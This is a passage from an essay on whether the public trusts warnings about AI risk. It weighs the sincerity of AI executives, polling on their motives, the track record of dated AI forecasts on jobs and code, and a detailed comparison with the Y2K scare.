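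Other people have risked money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Alexander also notes that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If predicting doom were good advertising, he would have a reason to do it too.

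Alexander also argues that the companies' leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a debate about the danger of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he talked on a podcast about getting AI developers to cooperate on safety. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

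Finally, Alexander argues that the plots would be "incredibly dumb". Events in September gave him some support, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Coxon's warning led "countless members of Congress" to call for new AI regulation. A company that only wanted to advertise a powerful product could publish its test results without telling customers that the product might kill them.

These arguments are strong against the idea that executives invented the danger to sell software, but weaker on some other points. The survey shows that many academics are worried, but not that they are as worried as company employees, because Alexander gives no matching figure for employees. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. Kokotajlo and Christiano also formed their views among people who shared them,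 which is Karpf's point. People who leave a company have much less reason to distort the truth, but they may still be mistaken.

People who were sincere in their early warnings about AI may still have become self-interested later. Those who expected AI to become enormously powerful were more likely to found AI companies, and someone can hold a belief for good reasons and still find it useful when raising money. One of Alexander's own examples shows both motives at OpenAI. In 2017 the company's policy adviser, whom Amodei had hired, gave a presentation on how to avoid a catastrophic arms race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept asking how they could raise more money and win.

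Questioning the motives behind a claim does not show whether it is true, whichever side does it. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that, to keep AI unregulated, industry insiders and political groups are promoting the story that warnings about AI are a plot. He acknowledges that well-funded groups also publicise the risks and deserve scepticism.

### Sincere and still not trusted

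Even if Alexander's case succeeds completely, it leaves the uncomfortable question of why people who really believe their work could destroy the world are still doing it at full speed. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, asks this in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) and describes "IS THIS SOME KIND OF DEATH CULT?" as a natural reaction.

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) disagrees with "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the view that worried companies should stop building and worried employees should quit. He would prefer a global pause, but if governments can't agree on one, he wants the companies that take the danger seriously to be ahead. They could then use their lead to study how to make very advanced AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

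This is a coherent reason for a frightened person to keep building, but it is also convenient for the company. Buterin objects that people who reason this way have, in practice, the same plan as people who openly want their own side to dominate, since both groups accelerate AI development on the grounds that they are the good guys.

A listener can accept Alexander's evidence that the warnings are sincere and trust the companies less because of it. Executives who believe their warnings are knowingly risking everyone's life, which the listener may consider worse than dishonestly exaggerating to sell software.

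### What the public believes about motives

Politico's poll of September 2026 provides the most direct evidence. According to The Express Tribune, about half of respondents thought the leaders who warn of extinction mean it, and 26% called the warnings marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Roughly a quarter chose neither. Landymore (2026) concludes in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that the sceptics are "a loud minority" and that the public mostly accepts what AI leaders say.

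That conclusion goes a little too far, because the question is about sincerity. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1%, but that Hubinger honestly believes it is 10%, would still say the leaders mean it. The poll also offered only one selfish motive, so people who suspect the leaders want favourable laws may have chosen either answer. It would be more direct to ask whether AI companies overstate the dangers, understate them or get them about right, and then the same about the benefits. The best evidence on benefits is Engagious' finding that focus groups disbelieved many of the industry's grander promises.

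A poll from before the warning shows how little people think of the companies' motives in general. In May 2026 CBS News (2026) asked adults whether AI companies and developers were encouraging the use of AI for each of four purposes:

| Purpose | All adults | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 86% | 75% |
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% | 86% | 74% |
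| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% | 68% | 78% |
| Make tasks easier for people | 68% | 63% | 72% |

Respondents could say yes to more than one purpose, and at least 49% must have said yes to both power and scientific advances (78 + 71 − 100 = 49). Many people evidently think the companies have both motives. The question was about why companies encourage people to use AI, not why they warn about it, so the 78% figure for power does not show that most people see the warnings as a bid for power.

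Combining two of the September polls shows how far sincerity and trust can come apart. Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If about 50% of the same public thinks these leaders mean their warnings, then at least 24% must think them sincere and still distrust them:

50 + 74 − 100 = 24

The figure is rough because the two pollsters interviewed different people and asked about slightly different groups of leaders. But it is about as large as the share of people who call the warnings marketing.

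### Who gives the number

The same estimate of 10% could have different effects depending on who gives it, because speakers have different things to gain and lose:

| Speaker | Possible gains | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Investment, a reputation for candour, rules that suit large companies | Customers, share price, freedom from regulation |
| Employee who stays | Standing among worried colleagues | The employer's goodwill, promotion |
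| Employee who resigns | Attention, a new career as a campaigner | Salary, unvested shares |
| Outside academic | Attention, research grants | Reputation, if colleagues think the claim foolish |

Kelley's theory predicts that the person who resigns will gain the most trust, and the chief executive the least. People who resign are easier to believe because their loss is visible, but a single resignation is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of quitting in alarm in a given year even if there is no danger. The chance that at least one of them will quit is:

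1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99%

The public would hear a sincere warning almost every year from a perfectly safe company. Knowing how many employees leave in alarm and what the rest think would be more informative than a single warning. Hubinger and Marks provided some of this information when they backed Coxon, but people who agree with a warning are more likely to reply to it in public than people who disagree. An anonymous survey of employees would be better evidence. It could also test Coxon's claim, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, that senior people are more frightened in private.

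Evidence on how people respond to different messengers on AI is thin. Brodeur and colleagues found almost no difference between a scientist and a journalist, neither of whom had an obvious stake. In Engagious' focus groups, liberals found a warning that cited company executives more convincing than conservatives did, although CBS News found that liberals are more likely to suspect the companies of seeking power. If people simply disbelieved those whose motives they suspect, liberals would have found the warning less convincing. Perhaps they took the warning as an admission, or perhaps they agreed with its content. Engagious did not present the same warning from a former employee or a professor, so its results can't show which messenger works best.

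A survey of young adults provides a rough check on whether executives earn trust by warning people. CNBC and Generation Labs asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine AI leaders to act responsibly, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. Amodei had been warning about AI for years, but 75% distrusted him, the same share as for Alphabet's Sundar Pichai. About 70% distrusted Altman and Elon Musk, and 65% distrusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who had the best result of the nine.

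The survey took place before September 2026, and many respondents may have known little about Amodei beyond his job. His warnings may also have made them distrust him less. A trial with different speakers could test this if participants first said what each speaker stands to gain or lose by giving the number. If psychological findings about motive apply to AI, an executive's warning should raise concern most among people who think it costs the company money.

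## Predictions that can be checked: job losses and other dated claims

Listeners who cannot tell why someone is making a claim can still check how that person's earlier claims turned out, if those claims had a date and an outcome that anyone can see. Forecasts about jobs usually have both, but many of the most alarming claims about AI have neither.

### What a quiet year shows

Suppose an expert puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at 10%. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk r follows from:

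(1 − r)^10 = 0.9, so r ≈ 1%

The expert expects any given year to pass safely with a probability of about 99%, and a sceptic who sees no danger expects it with a probability of 100%. A quiet year is what both of them predicted. Someone who began by thinking them equally likely to be right would barely change their mind:

P(expert is right, given a quiet year) = 0.99 / (0.99 + 1) ≈ 49.7%

The evidence would favour the sceptic by ten to one only after more than 200 years without a disaster. People who give such warnings often expect the danger to grow, so the early years are even less informative. Hubinger called the current risk low, so a safe 2027 would be almost no evidence against his warning.

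Extreme claims can still be tested. Williams's reported figure of 70% within three years comes to about 33% a year. A year without the predicted event would cut the same listener's belief in the figure from 50% to 40%, provided nobody had restrained AI during that year.

Forecasts about jobs have another advantage, which is that people will still be around if they come true. In May 2025 Amodei warned that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he gives a 60% chance to American unemployment passing 10% by May 2030, and a sceptic gives it 2%. A listener who starts at 50% would end up at one of two figures:

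- If unemployment passes 10%: 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.02) ≈ 97%
- If it does not: 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.98) ≈ 29%

Amodei can therefore gain a great deal of credibility or lose a fair amount, whereas someone who warns of extinction can only lose credibility, and would lose it slowly.

Axios paraphrased Amodei as saying that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. The word "could" makes the claim somewhat harder to check, because if that never happens, he can truthfully reply that he was describing a possibility. Journalists and pollsters have treated the claim as a prediction anyway, and they will probably judge it as one.

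### How some dated claims turned out

| Who and when | Claim | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will do better than radiologists, so people should stop training them | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Hospitals still need radiologists, and demand for them has grown |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Tesla will have "over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Missed; a much smaller driverless service runs in eight cities |
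| Expert forecasters, 2022 | AI is very unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | End of 2025 | AI reached it in July 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code, then perhaps essentially all of it | September 2025, then March 2026 | Late, but largely true at the leading AI companies |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Unemployment is 4.0%; still open |

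Hinton's claim about radiologists is the best-known failed prediction. He told a Toronto conference it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The same article puts the average radiologist's salary in 2025 at $571,000. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

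Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, separates what Hinton predicted from what he recommended. The prediction has held up better than the recommendation. Knowable Magazine describes researchers who now accept that AI may read some images more reliably than a skilled radiologist, and who are trying to work out how the two should share the job. But acting on the recommendation would have made radiologists scarcer as demand for them rose. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton admitted in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

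Musk has missed more than twenty dates for self-driving Teslas since 2013. In April 2026 he guessed that customers' cars would drive without supervision "probably in the fourth quarter" (Electrek, *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas*, 2026). Six months later Tesla's head of AI estimated "somewhere around Q2 next year" (Lambert, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, 2026). Here too the direction was right, since Tesla's robotaxis had driven over 3.3 million miles without a supervisor by October 2026, about eight years after the date Musk first gave for full autonomy.

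Amodei's forecast about code was seen as hype, but it largely came true after missing its six-month deadline. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* compared it with Google's and Microsoft's own figures for the share of code written by AI, which were between 20% and 30%. The Information, a technology news site, asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F.

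Amodei nevertheless said that the 90% figure was already true at Anthropic. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disputed this in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, estimating that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to its shared codebase. The share was probably closer to 90% if throwaway scripts were included, but the group doubted that most people had understood Amodei to be counting them.

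Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product had not written any code himself for more than two months. That March, *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, revisited the forecast. Its writer had marked the anniversary in a calendar and expected a laugh, but conceded that AI might well be producing 90% of all new code and that the true share was probably higher.

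The same post explains why the forecast could come true without programmers disappearing. Much of the new code is for programs that nobody would otherwise have written. If people still write 100 lines a day and AI adds 900, AI's share is 90%. A reader who took "90% of the code" to mean "90% of the programmers" would have been badly misled, even though the forecast was roughly accurate.

Sceptics also make wrong predictions, though fewer people keep lists of them. The forecasters in the table took part in the 2022 tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues wrote up in 2023. Its superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard in mathematics by 2025, and its AI specialists gave 8.6%. The same tournament produced some of the lowest published estimates of extinction risk. Those estimates depend partly on how fast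 AI improves, so underestimating progress in mathematics is a reason to trust them less, though it does not make them wrong.

In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of the economist Bryan Caplan's exams, Caplan bet that no AI would earn an A on five out of six of his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got its first A about two months later, and Caplan said he expected to lose the bet.

### The jobs forecast so far

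American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), slightly lower than when Amodei spoke. That rate makes the labour market look healthier than it is. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the labour force shrank by 1 million in a year. People who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. But even if all of that million had kept looking without finding work, the rate would be only about 4.6%, given a labour force of roughly 170 million.

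In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found that AI had had no material effect on unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, reports that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory did find that companies were hiring fewer young people for the jobs most exposed to AI, which is where Amodei expected the damage to begin. McCrory also predicted that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year, a claim that can be checked in July 2027.

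Neither result settles Amodei's forecast. Axios reported a common view that the losses would come gradually and then suddenly. If so, 18 months without large losses are weak evidence against the forecast, just as a year without catastrophe is weak evidence against a high p(doom). The 18 months are stronger evidence against a steady decline. If half of a group of jobs disappeared over five years at a constant rate, about 13% of the remaining jobs would go each year, and about 19% would be gone by now.

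Amodei has also kept revising his claims. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that when AI automates 90% of a job, people do far more of the remaining 10%, and in June he said lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. He may have been responding to new evidence, but whatever happens by 2030, both his admirers and his critics will be able to quote a statement that supports their view of him.

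### What people believe about their jobs

King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,000 British adults, in which 56% agreed with Amodei that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. So did 59% of about 500 employers. Only 25% of the public agreed with the World Economic Forum's forecast that AI will create twice as many jobs as it displaces by 2030.

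People found the alarming number easier to believe, as people did with messages about food colouring, so they were not simply agreeing with any large number. The wording may also have mattered, because "could eliminate" is a more modest claim than "will create". People did not overestimate everything either, since their median guess was that AI could perform or enhance tasks in 35% of British jobs, half the International Monetary Fund's estimate.

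Many may have believed the forecast because of what they had already seen. Nearly half knew that employers were advertising fewer entry-level vacancies than in 2022. The job site Adzuna had reported a 32% fall by June 2025, a month after Amodei spoke, so little of that fall is evidence that his forecast was right.

Fewer people were worried about their own jobs. In the same survey, 38% of workers were worried that AI would replace them and 55% were not. Most workers are past the entry level, so they can believe the forecast and still feel safe without wishful thinking. They may be more worried about their children.

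In YouGov's American polls, far fewer workers expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry in June 2025 than in August 2024. The later poll came weeks after Amodei's warning, so if the warning alarmed workers about their own industries, the effect was too small to reverse the decline. However, an international survey of 12,000 people by the consultancy Mercer found that the share of employees who feared losing their job to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40% in its 2026 report, according to the Miami Herald. Worry may have fallen and then risen again, as worry about extinction did, but the two surveys had different respondents and questions.

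People also sound less alarmed when they have to supply a number. Anthropic asked over 10,000 Americans what they expected by 2030, and they typically answered that unemployment would be about 5%, according to 葛 (2026), in *程序员转行电工？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That is half the low end of Amodei's range. About a tenth of respondents expected something like the most extreme of three scenarios that Anthropic's economists published with the survey, in which 8.3% of the workforce would have lost office work and not yet found another job. Adding ordinary unemployment of about 4% gives roughly 12%, so the outcome Amodei presented as a serious possibility within five years is close to his own economists' extreme case.

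### Whether people remember who was right

A speaker's record can affect trust only if listeners remember it, and people misremember even their own forecasts. Before Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When later asked to recall their answers, most students overstated the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened. Because of this tendency, called hindsight bias, accurate forecasters probably get less credit than they deserve, since listeners come to feel they knew the outcome all along.

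Inaccurate forecasters often escape blame as well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 political and economic experts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts journalists consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than the others. Experts who had been wrong often argued that they had only got the timing wrong, as Hinton did about radiologists. That defence is sometimes fair, as it largely was for Amodei's forecast about code.

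One spectacular success is a weak reason to trust a forecaster. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010) studied economists' forecasts in the Wall Street Journal and found that those who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to have worse records overall. People who often make extreme predictions will sometimes be right. If unemployment does pass 10%, Amodei will deserve more trust on jobs, but listeners should check his other forecasts before extending that trust to his 25% estimate.

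The AI cases suggest that people remember a forecast best when it concerns their own living or their money. In 2024, a trainee radiologist wrote in The New Republic about how notorious Hinton was in the profession for a remark he had made eight years earlier, when the writer was still at college. Tesla has acknowledged that cars with its older computer cannot drive unsupervised, although their owners paid for that ability. Lambert reports that before the company's October 2026 results, shareholders with 652,900 shares voted for a question about free upgrades, which Tesla skipped. People with less at stake seem to forget more easily. In CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026), a journalist who had written about Musk's missed dates for years had lost track of how far off the early ones were.

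People who remember a broken promise do not always withdraw their support, and a reputation for exaggeration can protect the speaker. Musk's last deadline of 2025 passed while Tesla's shares were near their record high, according to InsideEVs (2025). Investors may have discounted his dates long ago and bought the shares for other reasons. An American judge took a similar view in 2024, dismissing a lawsuit by Tesla investors on the grounds that Musk's statements about self-driving were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism.

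Amodei's jobs forecast concerns far more people's livelihoods than Hinton's or Musk's, so more people are likely to remember it. The King's College London survey is the first wave of a regular study, and later waves could show whether agreement with the forecast rises and falls with the unemployment rate. To learn about trust, the researchers would also have to ask respondents who made the forecast, what it was and whether it has come true.

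## Y2K: a warning that looked false afterwards

Y2K, short for "year 2000", was the fear that computers would fail when the date changed at midnight on 31 December 1999. Few warnings about technology have had such an exact deadline. The night passed quietly, and most Americans now remember the problem as exaggerated, though people who study the episode still disagree about whether it was.

### The fault and the repairs

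In the 1960s programmers kept data on punched cards with only 80 columns, and computer memory was expensive, so they wrote years with two digits and left out the "19". They assumed that nobody would still be using their programs in 2000. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, tells the story of Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, who received an invitation to join a class for four-year-olds in 1992 because her year of birth was "88". She was 104, but with two-digit years the sum came out as:

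92 − 88 = 4

The same kind of error would affect nearly every calculation with dates once the year became 00. A credit card that expired in 2000 could look 99 years out of date, and some personal computers would reset their clocks to 1980. Lifts, alarms and factory machines also contained small computers, called embedded systems, and often nobody knew whether these used dates. In 1997 Chrysler tested a car plant by setting its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and wouldn't let anyone in or out.

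Programmers knew how to fix the fault, but they had to find it in millions of lines of old code. Some rewrote the years with four digits. Others used a shortcut called windowing, in which a program might treat 00 to 49 as years in the 2000s and 50 to 99 as years in the 1900s. Companies also replaced a lot of equipment, some of it needlessly. Thomas, who led international Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte for several years, recalls that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, which forced customers to upgrade.

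### The predictions

Edward Yardeni, chief economist at the investment bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, put the chance of a global recession at 70%. Woudhuysen (1999), in *Y2K; or, Remembering one of the Great IT Panics*, joked that Yardeni had "made a living" from such forecasts. According to Tech Monitor, a book by the journalists Simon Reeve and Colin McGhee claimed that up to 90% of computers could malfunction and up to 50% of companies could be wiped out. According to Archives of IT, the research firm Forrester predicted serious failures in the most important systems of 300 of the world's largest corporations. Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist writer, expected the bug to sweep away modern society.

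Officials were more careful, though some of their phrases were just as dramatic. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's special committee on Y2K, said in June 1998 that Y2K might cause a worldwide recession with "absolute devastating economic consequences" in some places. In the full statement, quoted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999), he also said that it might be only "a bump in the road". John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's response, said that the world as we knew it would have ended if nobody had done any more after early 1998. His forecast was conditional, like Williams's 70% for AI.

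Forecasts of the cost were wrong in both directions. Estimates presented at a congressional hearing in April 1996 were $30 billion for the federal government and up to $600 billion worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*. The government eventually spent about $8.5 billion, less than a third of the forecast, but many companies had guessed far too low. By early 1999, AT&T had raised its estimate from $300 million to $900 million and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million, according to the Senate Special Committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). Estimates of worldwide spending range from $320 billion to $500 billion.

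The worst numerical error concerned embedded systems. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The earlier estimate was therefore 2,000 to 3,000 times too high. Most people who repeated it probably believed it, but few had tested enough chips to justify it.

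### What the public expected

Gallup (1999) asked Americans about Y2K five times in the year before the deadline, for USA Today and the National Science Foundation. These are the percentages who gave each answer:

| Answer | Dec 1998 | Mar 1999 | Aug 1999 | Nov 1999 | Dec 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard a great deal about Y2K | 39 | 56 | 64 | 70 | 67 |
| Y2K will cause major problems | 34 | 21 | 11 | 12 | 7 |
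| Y2K will cause major problems for me | 14 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Banking or accounting systems are likely to fail | 63 | 55 | 48 | 38 | 34 |
| Have stockpiled food and water, or plan to | 26 | 39 | 36 | 40 | 42 |
| Have withdrawn all money from the bank, or plan to | 16 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

People heard more about Y2K as the year went on but worried less. The news still carried warnings, along with reports of progress. In its August survey, Gallup also found widespread confidence in the repairs that government and big business were making, and this confidence is the most likely reason people worried less.

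The share of people who expected trouble still depended on the question. About ten days before 28 December, only 7% told Gallup that Y2K would cause major problems in the United States. On 28 December, 37% said major problems there were very or somewhat likely. Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000) also reports that 70% thought major problems were likely in other countries.

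Plans to stockpile food and water rose while fear fell, perhaps because a few extra tins cost little. People could also prepare without believing in a catastrophe. Koskinen expected no "national showstoppers" but told people to have torches, batteries, food and water for a long winter weekend, according to CBS News. Sandman, in *Y2K*, advised officials to recommend one level of preparation, with a stronger option for the very worried and a minimal one for sceptics.

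The rise in stockpiling may also have been smaller than it looks. Gallup read the list of precautions to half its sample and asked the other half to name their plans unprompted. In the unprompted half, 22% mentioned food in March and 20% in December, and 51% planned to do nothing. In CBS News' *Poll* (2000), taken after the date had passed, about a quarter of Americans said they had stocked up on food or water and 61% said they had done nothing. The unprompted answers were evidently closer to what people did.

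The psychologist Donald MacGregor studied Y2K as a case of social amplification, in which the press and other intermediaries strengthen or weaken a warning as they pass it on. His chapter *Public response to Y2K* (2003) describes newspaper predictions that ranged from a day or two of difficulty at the bank to the failure of financial markets, electricity and food distribution. According to the grant summary for his 1999 surveys, on Grantome, people who read such reports could only conclude that nobody completely understood the problem. Gallup's figures suggest that the coverage raised awareness of Y2K but that official reassurance outweighed its effect on fear. The chapter's subtitle also mentions "risk adaptation", which describes the public's behaviour in 1999 better than amplification does.

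### A quiet night and two explanations

On 2 January 2000, 1% of Americans told CBS News that they had experienced a Y2K problem. The Senate committee counted hundreds of faults worldwide, but none that caused serious disruption. Some credit card companies billed customers twice, the Hong Kong Futures Exchange suffered an outage, and a spy satellite system worked less well for a time. One fault did real harm when a medical computer that had worked perfectly for a decade began to miscalculate, and women at high risk were told they needed no further tests, according to an article by Thomas in Gulf Times.

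The official lists certainly missed some faults, because companies and governments had no reason to advertise them. The committee noted that 32 countries reported no incidents to the international centre collecting them, although reliable news services had reported faults in many of those countries. These gaps make it harder to judge how well the repairs worked, but a catastrophe would have been difficult to hide.

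In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted, and he bases much of his case on countries that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In September 1999 the Senate committee was worried about breakdowns in Italy, China and Russia (Los Angeles Times, *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*, 1999). A British body told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small American businesses that had not prepared.

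Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available in advance. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would happen during 1999, as computers began to process dates in the following year. That implied about twice as many failures in 2000, but no critical systems failed in 1999. Quiggin would have repaired critical systems beforehand and fixed the rest when they broke, a policy known as "fix on failure".

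The Senate committee offered several explanations for why less-prepared countries had few problems. Many countries depended less on computers than the United States did, and outsiders knew little about how much they relied on them. Countries that started late could copy American methods and tools, and they did more in the last two months of 1999 than anyone had realised. Multinational companies repaired their own foreign offices and pushed their host countries to prepare. Some organisations switched to manual operation for the night or set their clocks back.

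Quiggin finds the argument about copying hard to reconcile with the official account, in which engineers had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. If late starters could catch up so cheaply, Australia could have waited too. Quiggin also points out that old computer systems were supposed to be the most vulnerable, so less advanced countries should have suffered more.

Congressman Stephen Horn gave a different defence in Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), arguing that boards of directors would never have let private companies waste hundreds of millions of dollars. But directors also had to think about blame. A manager who waited and then had a failure could expect a lawsuit, whereas repairing everything was safe because a night without failures would look like success. Quiggin thinks this explains why the most expensive programmes were in English-speaking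 countries, where such lawsuits are common.

The dispute turns on how much countries like Italy really did. Suppose someone begins by thinking it equally likely that the danger was serious and that it was not. If it was serious, there was a 90% chance of a quiet night in a country that had made the repairs and a 20% chance in one that hadn't. If it was not serious, the chance was 99% in both. These numbers are invented. After a quiet night in the United States, the probability that the danger had been serious is:

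0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%

After a quiet night in Italy as well, it falls much further:

(0.90 × 0.20) / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 16%

If Italy had done enough unpublicized repair work to raise its chance of a quiet night from 20% to 60%, the answer would be about 36%. America's quiet night is almost no evidence either way, and Italy's is strong evidence only to the extent that Italy had not fixed its computers.

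Both sides agree on more than they appear to. Chrysler's test and the faults that occurred show that the problem was real, and Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed attention. The search for faulty chips in almost every kind of machine was probably poor value, given how few chips failed. But nobody could be sure of that until engineers had tested many of them.

### Who got the credit

The prevention paradox is that a danger looks like a false alarm once people have averted it. Some writers call this the preparedness paradox, because epidemiologists already used "prevention paradox" for the observation that most cases of a disease can come from the many people at low risk. Thomas writes in the Gulf Times article that those who worked nights and weekends to meet the Y2K deadline are angry when people think that "because we succeeded, the threat was not serious".

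The complaint is fair, but anyone who has raised a false alarm can make it too. Quiggin notes that officials could always credit their own work when nothing went wrong. Telling a successful repair from an unnecessary one requires looking at places that made no repairs, which is why Italy matters.

Most Americans did not dismiss the Y2K warnings at first. In the last days of 1999, 59% told Gallup that the warnings were a necessary precaution, and 38% called them an unnecessary overreaction. On 2 January 2000, 63% told CBS News that there had been few problems because of the time and effort spent fixing them, and 32% said that the problems had not been serious to begin with. When YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over in January 2024, only 14% called Y2K a serious problem that was effectively managed. Another 68% called it "an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources", and the rest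 were unsure.

The two polls are only roughly comparable, because YouGov's wording combined exaggeration with waste and its youngest respondents were small children in 1999. Still, opinion moved from about two to one in favour of the repairs to nearly five to one against them, a shift too large to blame entirely on wording. People who remembered being concerned were more likely to credit the repairs (25%, compared with 9% of the others). The repair work was mostly invisible, and people seem to have forgotten it sooner than they forgot the warnings.

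Americans' memories of their own worry seem to have changed within weeks. Two weeks before January 1, 2000, 29% told Gallup that they were at least somewhat concerned about Y2K. On January 2, 16% told CBS News that they had been at least somewhat worried about serious problems. The questions differ slightly, but the gap looks like the hindsight bias that Fischhoff and Beyth found. In 2024, 32% remembered being concerned themselves, while 72% remembered that most other people had been.

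### Whether Y2K damaged trust

Many people say Y2K discredited the experts. Thomas describes a growing feeling that it was a myth or a scam "invented by rapacious consultants", and The World Today's *2000s* (2015) concedes that the scare may have felt like a con. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* expresses concern that people have drawn exactly the wrong lessons. These are impressions of the public mood, and no published survey seems to have followed the same people's trust in computer experts, technology companies or official warnings from before 1 January 2000 to well after it. The attacks of September 2001 then changed American attitudes to government so much that a small effect of Y2K would be very hard to find.

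YouGov's results give some reason to doubt that Y2K did great damage to trust. Although 68% thought the problem was exaggerated, more people approved than disapproved of how computer companies, banks and the government had handled it. People can think a warning was exaggerated without coming to distrust those who gave it, at least when those who gave it also worked on the problem and the cost to each household was small. This is consistent with the cry-wolf studies, in which false alarms did most harm when they were frequent and expensive. But people who approved of how Y2K was handled may still not believe the next warning.

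CBS News measured one change that resembles a loss of concern after a false alarm. Americans had also heard warnings of terrorist attacks on New Year's Eve, and when none happened, 59% credited government precautions. Even so, the share who expected terrorism to increase in the new century fell from 69% in mid-December to 45% on 2 January. People drew reassurance from one peaceful night, although it was weak evidence about the century ahead.

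### How far the comparison with AI goes

With both Y2K and AI, technical insiders warned of a danger that the public could not judge for itself, other experts disputed their figures, and people suspected them of profiting from the alarm. The Oregon Survey Research Laboratory's *Y2K Perceptions Survey* (1999) included a question about whether the problem "has only been created so some people can make money". Unlike the Y2K consultants, who sold repairs, AI companies sell the technology they warn about.

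Engineers understood the Y2K fault, could test for it by moving a clock forward, and knew how to fix it. Concern fell in 1999 as people heard that the repairs were nearly done. Nobody can offer that reassurance about superintelligence yet, since Hubinger said that Anthropic did not have a plan for keeping it in line with human intentions. If confidence in the repairs calmed people about Y2K, concern about AI is unlikely to fade in the same way until someone can show that a remedy works.

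Y2K also had a fixed date, after which everyone could see that the power had stayed on. Most warnings about AI have no such date, so any loss of trust is likely to be slower and less complete. There would also be no moment when the public might thank the people who helped to prevent a disaster, as it briefly did in January 2000.

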